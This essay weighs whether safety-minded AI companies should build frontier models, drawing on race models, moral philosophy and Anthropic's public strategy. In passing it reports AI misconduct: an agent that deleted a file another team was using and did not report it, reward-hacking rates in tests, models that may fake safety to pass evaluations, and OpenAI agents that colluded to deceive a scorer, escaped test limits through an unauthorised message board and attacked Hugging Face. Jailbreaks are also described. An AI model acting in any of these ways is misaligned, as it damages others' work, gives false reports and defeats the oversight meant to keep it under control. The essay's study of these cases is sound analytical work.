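Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own safety level while the others keep theirs. In the simplest version, none of the *n* teams knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth the safety level times *e*. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the 1-in-*n* case where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance when the safety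 level is µ/(*en*). If µ is at least *en*, every team chooses complete safety.

In another version each team knows its own capability, and in a third everybody knows everybody's. With µ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows everybody's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, *e* = 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **Five teams, *e* = 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |
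| **Two teams, *e* = 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Five teams, *e* = 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams always increases the danger, and adding teams usually does too. The exception can arise when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a winner among many teams is unlikely to be weak, so extra teams make the race safer if skill matters enough. For example, with µ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

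Surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to compensate by taking risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. It can be more dangerous for every team to know all the teams' capabilities than for each to know only its own, but the reverse can also be true when enmity and µ are both low.

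A careful newcomer adds a team, which makes the race more dangerous in most versions of the model. This suggests that *d* is positive. A safety-minded group that joined an existing company would leave the number of teams unchanged, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging groups to merge. They also recommend building trust and agreeing on common aims, because these reduce enmity. Saying that a rival must not win, even with an AI that works as intended, increases it.

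All the teams in the model want the same things and respond to the same incentives. None is careful out of conviction, so the model can't show that a company with different motives would give in. It also assumes that precautions always slow a team down. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the model, objected that an AI might have to be safe in some respects to be effective in the real world, and suggested adding a government regulator. Both changes could give teams a reason to be careful, but they would do less to encourage precautions against rare catastrophes, which customers rarely notice.

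*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) sets out two conditions under which good intentions are least likely to survive. Each competitor must do better by defecting than by holding back, whatever the others do, and all of them must be better off if everyone holds back than if no one does. If both conditions hold, the only equilibrium in a single round is for everyone to defect. Dasdan argues that AI development has this structure when its payoffs meet the conditions. It is far from certain that they do, since a company that fears extinction may not gain by cutting corners.

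Companies also compete for many rounds, and repetition can sustain restraint if they care enough about the future and can detect and punish cheating. For this, they need to know how careful their rivals are. The risk in the model by Armstrong and colleagues rises with a different kind of knowledge, which is how capable rivals are.

### George and the weapons laboratory

Philosophers argued about the same step in the 1970s, in discussing weapons research. In Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who has just finished a doctorate and can't find work. George's health is poor, and his wife has to work, which is hurting their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the research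 will continue anyway, and that if George refuses, the job will go to someone without scruples who is likely to push it along faster.

George's case favours taking part more than a new AI company's does, because there is only one post and by taking it he keeps the zealous rival out. In the entry model, *s* would be 100%, *d* would have no effect, and taking the job would help whenever George did less damage than the rival would have. Someone who takes an existing job at a frontier company may be in a similar position, but a founder is not, because the zealous rivals keep working too.

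Williams still thought George would be wrong to accept. Utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most happiness overall, makes each person as responsible for harms they fail to prevent as for harms they cause. Williams called this negative responsibility. It means George has to make weapons only because his rival is keen, and could refuse if the rival were lazy.

Williams objected that some commitments are what a person's life is about, and that it is unfair to require George to drop one whenever other people's plans change the result of a calculation. Williams used "integrity" to mean acting from such commitments, so giving one up would do more to George than leave him with a bad conscience to weigh against a salary.

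Williams did not think integrity always outweighs consequences. In his other example, Jim, a visitor to a South American town, finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot.

Defenders of frontier companies can say that the risk of extinction makes their choice more like Jim's than George's. But Jim knows what will happen if he refuses, and the victims are begging him to accept. In a later essay, *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, Williams accepted that the more horrible an action is, the more probable its good result must be. A company that cannot tell whether its entry raises or lowers the total risk is far less certain of the result than Jim is.

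### What else the job changes

Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, took the consequentialist side, which judges actions by their results. He began with a scientist about to work on chemical and biological weapons, who agrees that the country shouldn't do the research but points out, correctly, that someone else will do it otherwise. Glover noted that almost any wrong could be excused this way, since somebody will always agree to be a hired killer or run a gas chamber. But he thought the argument was hard to refute if only results matter.

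Glover answered by counting more of the consequences. A scientist who takes the weapons job gives up the chance to do useful research, which the other candidates would be less likely to look for if they were turned down. Refusing on principle may slightly change what colleagues think of weapons work, and it lets the scientist campaign against that work without seeming a hypocrite. A scientist who takes the job intending to work slowly will have to deceive people constantly, and the habit may spread to the rest of life. Glover admitted that these considerations might not be enough, and that a scientist with little influence, a large family and no other prospects could be right to take the job.

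These side effects are probably larger in AI. Williams dismissed the effect of George's example on others because George had no public role. The founders of a frontier company do have one, and by starting it they signal to other researchers that building dangerous AI is something a responsible person can do. Glover also described spirals, in which a small effect feeds on itself, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. A careful company could start a spiral if each new competitor convinces the next group of worried researchers that they need a company too.

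An employee might reply that one person's effect on the race is too small to matter. Glover answered this kind of excuse with a story about 100 armed bandits who steal lunch from 100 villagers, each of whom has 100 beans. The bandits later have doubts, so on their next raid each takes just one bean from every plate. No bandit now noticeably harms any villager, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a share of the total harm. The same goes for a thousand engineers who together speed up a race. The principle doesn't settle the case of an engineer whom the company would immediately replace, since refusing would leave the total harm unchanged.

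Glover was unimpressed by people who refuse to take part, whatever the results. He named their attitude after Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that lies might come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. To someone who judges actions by their results, following this principle when it makes things worse puts one's own moral purity ahead of other people's welfare. Glover called this a "possessive attitude" to one's own virtue.

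In the later essay, Williams replied that self-indulgence depends on the motive. People who refuse to kill because they hate killing are thinking about the killing. They are self-indulgent only if they care instead about seeing themselves as people who would never kill. A utilitarian can have the same fault, by caring more about being a benefactor than about anyone who benefits. The reply is convincing, and it applies to both sides of the AI dispute, since a campaigner may enjoy feeling blameless and a researcher at a frontier company may enjoy being the responsible one among their colleagues.

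### Complicity

People who knowingly contribute to a wrong can be complicit in it even if it would have happened without them. In *What Deontological Bars?*, Alexander asks whether this kind of complicity rules out supporting the less dangerous of two AI companies. The bars in the title are moral rules that people should keep even when breaking them seems likely to do good. He supposes that one company's product has a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe and the other's has an 80% chance, and mentions a poll that asked whether people would become concentration camp guards if they could be only 90% as brutal as their colleagues.

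In the entry model, cutting a risk from 90% to 80% is worth as much as cutting it from 20% to 10%. Many people who would work for a company with a 10% risk would refuse to work for one with an 80% risk, so they must care about something besides the size of the reduction.

One reason for such rules is that far more people think they are brilliant forecasters than really are. This is a particular problem for the argument from careful entry, because several companies may each believe they are the careful one, when at most one can be safer than all the rest.

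Alexander tentatively proposes that people shouldn't do what would be bad if everyone did it, unless so many others already break this rule that following it means losing to them. Ukraine may therefore keep an army, although the world would be better if no country had one. He concludes that supporting an AI company is allowed, because AI companies already have so many supporters and so much money. But he notices that the same reasoning would allow someone to take the guard's job, which suggests that the exception is too broad. Ukraine's army protects people from an attacker, whereas the guard works for the attacker. A company that builds a dangerous AI to beat a more dangerous one resembles both, because it is trying to protect people from the other AI but its own may kill them.

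A reply, *Deontological bars should reference the actor’s beliefs*, argues that people break such a rule only if they themselves believe the company is likely to cause great harm. If they don't, critics should argue with them about the facts instead of accusing them of wrongdoing. This seems right about an engineer who thinks talk of extinction is nonsense. The argument helps much less to defend people who join a frontier company because they fear AI, since they already believe their employer's product could be catastrophic.

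They need another defence, and Joe Carlsmith offers one in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its model, Claude. He thinks the company probably does more good than harm, though he is less confident of this than he would like, and he doesn't treat it as decisive. He thinks a person can be right to do safety work at a company that does net harm if their own work does good. He also accepts that his joining may make people trust the company too much, and he published the essay partly to show how far his endorsement went. His defence suits people whose work mainly makes models safer, but it covers colleagues who make the models more capable only if the company as a whole does good.

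### Testing and guarding

An organisation that only tests or guards other people's models has no chance of building advanced AI first, so *s* is zero in the entry model. The organisation helps whenever its work makes the builders less dangerous, which is when *d* is negative. This case is much easier to make than a developer's, because the organisation doesn't need to be safer than a rival developer or stay careful while trying to win a race.

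Safety work within AI development can still fail. A test may give a company or government too much confidence in a model, or show developers how to make a model more capable. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, publishing exactly how capable each company's models are could also increase the danger, whereas reports on their precautions could help companies check that their rivals are holding back too. Guarding model weights limits the number of competitors, because a thief who copies them can compete without paying for training. But it also protects the company's investment, which makes frontier development slightly more attractive.

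Replaceability can also weaken the case for taking part. If another group would run the same tests just as well, a tester does little good, just as an easily replaced weapons chemist does little harm. Testers therefore add most where nobody else has the skill, access or independence to do the work.

The moral objection is weaker as well. Suppose the older chemist had offered George a job inspecting the laboratory for leaks. George could take it and still oppose the weapons, since preventing leaks serves the same purpose. He might worry that his presence made the laboratory look respectable, but he could reduce that effect by publishing what he found. Safety research inside a frontier company falls between inspecting the laboratory and making the weapons, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it easier to sell.

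## Safety-minded companies that build frontier models

Anthropic is the best test of entering frontier AI development with safety in mind, because its founders explained their reasons publicly and it now has a record of about five years. OpenAI tried something similar earlier.

### OpenAI's charter

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in 2015, partly because they did not trust Google, which had bought DeepMind the year before, to control advanced AI. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because advocating for good policy and safety would not be enough. It also feared "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", so it promised that if a careful project that shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping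 it. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

The promise would reduce the number of competing teams, as Armstrong and colleagues recommend. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to AGI, and a company that trusts itself more than its rivals will rarely find one that qualifies. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's leaders were openly discussing the arrival of AGI, yet OpenAI and Anthropic were still competing.

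OpenAI added a for-profit arm in 2019 and raised $1 billion from Microsoft. In 2020 it began selling access to GPT-3, a language model whose development Dario Amodei had helped to lead. Amodei and several colleagues, who distrusted OpenAI's leaders, then left and founded Anthropic. OpenAI's founders had likewise distrusted Google, and both groups added a competitor to the field because they wanted careful people in charge.

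### Why safety researchers might need frontier models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is the company's fullest early account of its strategy. Anthropic believes that researchers make faster progress in close contact with the thing they study, and that theorists working alone may fix on problems that never arise and miss ones that do. Small models would be enough for experiments if they behaved like large ones. Anthropic thinks they don't, partly because models can change suddenly as they grow, and gives four more specific reasons for working at the frontier:

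- Many of the most serious dangers may arise only in systems near human level, and researchers may be unable to make progress on them without such systems.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and corrects its own answers using written principles. Another is debate, in which models argue against each other to help a human judge.
- The main worry is about future models, so researchers need to see how safety methods hold up as models grow.
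- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, the world will need compelling evidence, which Anthropic expects to come only from work on large models.

These are good reasons for safety researchers to have access to frontier models, but they don't show that the researchers need their own company. Anthropic partly anticipates this in a footnote, pointing out that outsiders who can only send questions to a model cannot study its inner workings or retrain it. However, safety researchers at OpenAI or Google can do both. The case for a separate company therefore also depends on the claim that other companies would not give safety enough priority or put research results into their products quickly. The departures from OpenAI are some evidence for that claim.

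In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers. He compares studying them for that purpose to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He calls the models of 2026 "an almost endless gold mine of insight". This supports the first of the four reasons, but it also suggests that safety research on the frontier models of 2023 was worth less than Anthropic implied at the time. A defender can reply that the company had to be at the frontier in 2023 to be there in 2026, though that argument would justify staying in the race in any year.

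Anthropic admitted from the start that research meant to improve safety might speed up dangerous technology. It also feared that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers working on models far behind the frontier. As a compromise, it generally did not publish research that made models more capable. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and released it only after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

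The compromise is harder to apply to research that makes models both safer and more useful. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Anthropic is right to count it as safety research, since later safety methods grew out of it, but critics are also right that it turned raw language models into products people would pay for.

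### Planning for three levels of difficulty

Anthropic was unsure how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe, so it planned for three cases. In the optimistic case, existing methods are largely sufficient. Anthropic's safety research would then matter less, and the company might turn to helping policymakers with problems such as misuse, automation and shifts in international power. In the intermediate case, catastrophe is plausible but a large scientific effort can prevent it. Anthropic expected to do the most good in this case, by finding safe ways to train powerful systems and spreading those methods to other developers.

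In the pessimistic case, nobody can control a system that is much more capable than people. Anthropic's job would then be to gather evidence of this and "sound the alarm", so that the world's institutions could prevent anyone from building one. If the problem were nearly hopeless, the job could include halting AI progress while research continued. Anthropic's plan therefore included a halt from early on, if the evidence called for one.

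Anthropic warned that the pessimistic case might look like the optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, because a model that is only pretending to be safe can pass even hard tests. It hoped to tell the two apart through mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a model computes its answers. Anthropic's plan lists the failure of safety methods as one key sign of the pessimistic case, but sets no result or date at which the company would conclude that they had failed.

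Anthropic also wrote that it should act as though the pessimistic case might be true until it has enough evidence to the contrary. It takes this to mean looking for that evidence while building more powerful models, whereas campaigners for a halt think it means not building them. Anthropic's approach is safe only if the evidence comes before someone builds a model that nobody can control.

### "Coming regardless"

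Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) contains a shorter and blunter version of the argument. It describes at length the values and behaviour that the company wants from its model, and Anthropic uses it in training, so Claude learns the company's reasons for building it. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, who wrote it, call Anthropic's position "peculiar", since the company is developing what it thinks may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history, and they describe this as a calculated bet. "If powerful AI is coming regardless", they write, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

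The 2023 text is more hedged. Anthropic wrote that AI progress "might slow or halt", although it would probably continue. The company thought its picture of rapid progress was more likely right than wrong, but acknowledged that its own work might have biased its judgement. It said it might prefer a transition lasting centuries, but had to prepare for the faster one it expected.

The two texts also argue for different things. The 2026 passage cites the 2023 text for support, but the 2023 text mostly explains why safety research needs large models, while the 2026 passage is about who should build frontier models. Its argument for careful entry assumes, among other things, that the newcomer does not speed up its rivals much. The 2023 text at least discusses the danger of acceleration, which the 2026 passage does not mention.

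"Regardless" has the same ambiguity as "inevitable", since it can mean whatever Anthropic does or whatever anybody does. Anthropic needs something closer to the second meaning to justify putting its effort into building AI instead of working for a halt. The word "if" also makes the statement conditional, so it is not strictly a prediction, though the company acts as if the condition is true.

Later in the document, Askell and colleagues write that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. They also call Claude's commercial success "central to our mission", because it pays for frontier research and gives Anthropic more influence over policy and the industry. These statements are compatible, but they mean Anthropic is relying on commercial pressure that it thinks a wiser world would probably reduce.

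### How a race to the top should work

Anthropic hopes to influence its rivals through what Amodei calls a "race to the top". He describes this as showing that a company can build carefully and succeed commercially, and as making safety something AI companies compete on.

This requires several steps. A careful company builds a model good enough to attract customers and strong researchers. It adopts a safety practice that costs it something, and still makes money. Customers, job applicants, journalists or officials notice and ask why other companies aren't doing the same. Rivals copy the practice to avoid losing business, staff or goodwill. Once several companies have adopted it, governments can require it of the rest, who can no longer plausibly call it impossible. In the entry model, a successful race to the top would make *d* negative, because the newcomer's example would make everybody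 else safer.

Efforts to spread safety practices through competition can fail in fairly predictable ways. Customers can easily compare price and speed, but they can't easily see how well a company has tested whether its model could help someone make biological weapons. Rivals will copy a practice that is easy to adopt, though it may not achieve much. If a practice slows a company down a lot, rivals may gain more by overtaking that company than by copying the practice.

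### What rivals copied

The record is mixed. The table gives four practices that Anthropic adopted early.

| Practice | Anthropic | Rivals | How closely they followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety framework** | September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023; Google DeepMind, May 2024; Meta and xAI (a draft), February 2025 | Same basic idea, but each company sets its own thresholds and can rewrite them |
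| **Published principles for a model's behaviour** | May 2023 | OpenAI, May 2024 | Similar purpose, different content |
| **Stronger safeguards against biological misuse** | May 2025 | OpenAI, July 2025 | Close; both companies acted as a precaution, without proof that the model was dangerous |
| **Team studying the welfare of AI models** | By 2025 | None by January 2026 | Not copied |

Safety frameworks are the strongest evidence for the race to the top. OpenAI published one within three months of Anthropic, and the other large American developers eventually did too. But governments were partly responsible. Google DeepMind published its framework days before a summit in Seoul, where 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish one. Meta and xAI published theirs around the deadline, which was the next summit, in Paris. METR had also been promoting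 the idea. Anthropic's example probably helped by giving officials something concrete to ask for, but there is little sign that Meta or xAI acted because they were losing customers.

Competition can also weaken these practices. In 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic has loosened its policy too, and some of its supporters see the change as a retreat.

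Work on model welfare asks whether AI systems might have experiences that matter morally. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Anthropic's public stance on this set it apart from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that other companies had no model welfare team. This is a weak test of the race to the top, since welfare work has little to do with preventing catastrophe and few customers ask for it. But it suggests that without outside pressure, other companies may not adopt a practice that one company starts.

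Companies that copy the leader's safety practices also copy its gaps. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares testing at eight companies. It records some good practices at Anthropic, which ran its final safety tests on the same version of the model that it released and tested whether the model could help people with little expertise through the main steps of a biological attack. But Anthropic did no testing for chemical weapons, so a rival that copied it exactly would not have tested for them either.

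Anthropic most recently offered to give embedded evaluators continuing access to the company. Amodei made this pledge without waiting for anyone else, but he also called on governments to require other frontier companies to match it. He doesn't seem to expect Anthropic's example to be enough.

### Did Anthropic speed up the race?

In September 2025 a critic posted a long case against Anthropic on two online forums about AI risk. The critic argued that the company's founders had acted as "moderate accelerationists", who worried about safety but repeatedly chose to speed AI up. The post is openly one-sided, but it is the most detailed version of the charge.

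Before Anthropic existed, several of its future founders worked out scaling laws at OpenAI. These laws predict how much a model improves with more data, more computing power and greater size. They published the laws in January 2020 and in the same year described GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on about 10,000 chips when researchers considered a few dozen a lot. The critic argues that this work showed every competitor what to do. Researchers at Google, DeepMind and Meta began pressing for large language models, although their executives did not commit huge sums until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

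Anthropic acknowledges its founders' role, and wrote in 2023 that members of its team had developed scaling laws and led the effort to train GPT-3. The dispute is about what difference their work made, and the critic responds to three defences of that work.

- **Somebody else would have done it.** Google had invented the transformer, the design behind these models, but its leaders turned down a proposal to pool their computing power and train one giant model. The critic concludes that without OpenAI a product like ChatGPT would have arrived at least a few years later, but offers this only as a guess.
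- **Getting ahead would leave time to make the models safe.** OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 within months, apparently against Amodei's wishes.
- **Using the available chips early would avoid a sudden jump later.** If developers held back while chips piled up, the argument goes, somebody could later use them all at once and make AI far more capable almost overnight. The critic replies that demand for chips led manufacturers to make more of them.

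The case is fairly strong for the OpenAI years. It is weaker for Anthropic's first two years, when the company had Claude and did not release it. That restraint kept Anthropic from starting the AI boom, but OpenAI started it anyway by releasing ChatGPT. This is good evidence that no single company could stop AI, and it also shows that one company's restraint achieved little.

Anthropic competed harder after that. An investor document leaked in April 2023 described a planned model ten times more capable than the best then available, at a cost of a billion dollars over 18 months. In 2023 Anthropic was also the first to offer a model that could take in about 75,000 words at once. Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, became popular with programmers. In October 2024 Anthropic released an early agent that could operate a computer. OpenAI released an agent for using websites three months later,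 as rivals copied Anthropic's products about as quickly as they copied its safety practices.

Some supporters felt misled because they had understood that Anthropic would not push the frontier forward. Employees have reportedly answered that the company never explicitly committed to this. The wording of the 2023 text supports the employees, though it is easy to see why readers expected more. Anthropic wrote that it did not "wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress", but gave this as its reason for not publishing research. It promised only to be "thoughtful" about demonstrating what its models could do.

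The critic got several replies. An employee who had joined in 2021 said that many of the critic's factual claims were wrong and disputed the reliability of some sources, but gave few details. This employee had written down in advance what would be grounds for quitting, such as a severe or wilful breach of the company's safety policy, and did not think any of these had occurred. An early investor said that the founders could easily have raised money elsewhere, and that refusing to invest would not obviously have led to a better outcome.

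Another commenter argued that when people who fear AI refuse to work on it, the main effect is that people who don't fear it do the work. A smaller effect is delay, and the commenter asked how long the delay would have to be to make refusing worthwhile. The answer depends on when the delay happens. Amodei thinks a delay before 2023 would have done little good, because researchers had no models worth studying. But he thinks that even one or two more years now, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for alignment.

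If he is right, what matters most is the time between the first models that can teach researchers about the danger and the first that can cause a catastrophe. Speeding up GPT-3 moved that whole period earlier, which did limited harm, although governments lost time to prepare. Speeding up AI since then has shortened the period itself. Amodei writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build its successors, and that this is happening at Anthropic too. METR broadly agreed in its November 2026 assessment of the company. Anthropic has put much of its effort into models that write code, which is a large part of building AI, so its recent work probably takes away more of that period than the scaling research its critics complain about most.

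### How often the models cheat

If careful companies build safer models, outside tests should eventually show it. The security company Gray Swan launched a public record of such tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, on 1 December 2026. It includes a measure of reward hacking, in which an agent appears to succeed without properly doing its job. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that Gray Swan asked to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

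Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios, repeating each variant five times. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

| Model | Company | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
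| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. The large differences in the table are surely real, but the small ones may not be. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, and Gray Swan gives a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8% for it. With only 25 scenarios, a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%. Claude Fable 5.2's result could therefore come from consistent cheating in one kind of situation or occasional cheating in many, which would require different remedies.

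The score measures how often an agent cheats on ordinary tasks. It does not measure how much damage the cheating would do, whether a model has hidden aims, or how it would behave if it suspected a test. It also does not cover models that the companies have not released. A more capable model that cheats less often could still be more dangerous, because its cheating could do more harm.

Other tests put the companies in a different order. Google's newest models were among the most resistant to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The UK's AI Security Institute measured cheating in cybersecurity tests, where models must find a hidden piece of text while staying within set limits. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 11.4% to 14.1% for three OpenAI models and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus, with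 475 runs for each model. These were older models, and the gap between Claude's 9.1% and the 12.6% of OpenAI's newest model in the test could be due to chance. The institute also found that models, when asked afterwards, described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy. It also sells private tests to AI developers, and its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. These ties are a good reason for someone else to repeat the tests, though they don't justify rejecting the results.

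The results support the idea of a race to the top more than they help Anthropic. According to The Decoder, the institute concluded that cheating depends substantially on how a company trains its model, not just on how capable the model is, so companies can reduce it. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that Kolter hopes the tracker will start such a race. Public scores could make that more likely by letting customers see a difference that companies could otherwise hide.

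But OpenAI had the best score, so the company founded for safety does not necessarily make the safest model, at least on this measure. OpenAI also had a strong reason of its own to reduce cheating, because in July about 1,200 of its agents had worked together to deceive an automatic scorer and had attacked Hugging Face in the same incident. That public failure may have done as much as Anthropic's example to make OpenAI careful.

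### What the staff think

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced in September 2026 that he was leaving to avoid contributing to a race between Anthropic and OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He accused both of racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon, Axios reported. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan" for aligning superintelligence, and that it was unclear whether one was on the way. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written two days before Coxon's announcement that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

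Coxon and Hubinger disagree less about the danger than about what to do. Hubinger can justify staying by arguing that a worse company would gain if Anthropic's alignment researchers left, though Coxon can reply that their presence makes the race look responsible. Hubinger's admission matters more than either decision, because alignment is his job and he had little to gain by understating the company's progress. It doesn't prove that Anthropic is in its own pessimistic case, since the company may still find a plan. But under the 2023 text, the company was to assume the worst until it had evidence otherwise, and Hubinger, its head of alignment science, was saying that the evidence did not exist. Within days, Amodei called for a slowdown, which at least partly fulfilled Anthropic's promise to sound the alarm.

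Axios reported that executives and researchers at these companies increasingly saw a race they could not safely slow on their own. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described agents that might earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks beyond human control. He thought a loss of control was "entirely possible if we do not act". Alex Bores, a New York state lawmaker, was sceptical of the companies because technology firms have often said one thing and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits. OpenAI said it was working on safeguards that governments had not yet required, including a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents, but Ball admitted that it did not have one yet.

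A company could respond to such doubts by keeping its strongest models for internal use. That alone would not make them safe, since the attack on Hugging Face began inside a test. It would also weaken the race to the top, because customers and rivals cannot compare the safety of unreleased models.

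## Describing AI risk as a security problem

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face had an ordinary security problem, because an intruder had broken into its computers. OpenAI's problem was more unusual, because the intruder was its own model. Organisations that work within AI development now often use the word "security" for both kinds of problem. The word suits their position, since people usually secure things they intend to keep using.

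### Five things to secure

"AI security" can mean any of five kinds of protection. The narrowest is protecting model weights from thieves, such as a foreign intelligence service that breaks into a company's servers. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a survey of writing that compares AI with nuclear technology, includes securing weights among the national security measures that scholars have proposed.

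Once a company releases a model, it also has to protect the model from manipulation. In a jailbreak, for example, a user finds wording that makes a model answer a request its developers trained it to refuse.

Protecting the public from people who misuse a model is a job for the police as well as for developers. The UK's AI Security Institute has a team that works with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, on crimes such as using AI to make sexual images of children.

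Protecting people from a misaligned model is a different security problem because the danger comes from the model itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unauthorised message board, according to *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from the chair of the House of Commons science committee to the minister for AI.

Finally, a society can become better able to absorb shocks. In late November 2026 a cyberattack forced services at Britain's work and pensions ministry offline. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said there was evidence that AI had assisted it, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A ministry with a backup way to pay pensions would be safer whether a criminal, a foreign state or a misaligned model had launched the attack.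 Muncaster (2026) reported in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* that the government had already announced a package of national defences in October, including legislative changes and new arrangements for responding to incidents.

These protections partly support one another. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) notes that security is often a precondition of safety. For example, a jailbreak can be the first step in misuse. But achieving one protection does not ensure the others, since a company could prevent all theft of its model weights and still train a misaligned model.

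*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) separates the two terms by intent, with safety covering accidental failures and security covering deliberate attacks. Misuse falls between them, because the user means harm and the developer does not. Misalignment is also hard to classify, because no outsider is attacking, yet a model that looks for ways around its limits behaves more like an attacker than a faulty component. This is the best reason for treating misalignment as a security problem, since engineers who guard against accidental failures can assume that the system will not try to deceive them.

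Organisations often move between these senses without saying so. In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research treats both cyberattacks by malicious people and the loss of control of AI systems as threats to national security, and proposes one legal regime for both. Grouping them does no harm here, because a government would want to hear about either kind of incident. But readers may mistake evidence about one protection for evidence about another. For example, a company's evidence that its model resists jailbreaks does not establish how the model behaves when nobody is manipulating it.

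### Flaws to patch and a vulnerable world

To a software engineer, a vulnerability is a flaw in a particular system. A researcher who finds one tells the maker privately, the maker issues a fix, and the researcher then publishes the details so that others can learn from them. AI testers have adopted this routine. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the UK institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before their release. Models are harder to patch than ordinary software because there is no faulty line of code to correct, but the aim is still to find the flaw and remove it.

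In his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "vulnerability" to mean a weakness of civilisation as a whole. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed in their effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back.

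Bostrom asks readers to suppose that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could not remove all the glass, metal and batteries from the world, and there would be no flaw in a particular system that anyone could patch. They also could not keep the method secret for long, because other physicists would rediscover it, and warning those physicists would mean telling them what to look for.

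His hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where national security is at stake.
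- People have very varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a drop in world output of more than half for over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

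He describes four ways a technology could make the world vulnerable. The last column of the table shows how AI might fit each one, using examples that are not his.

| Vulnerability | Bostrom's example | A possible version with AI |
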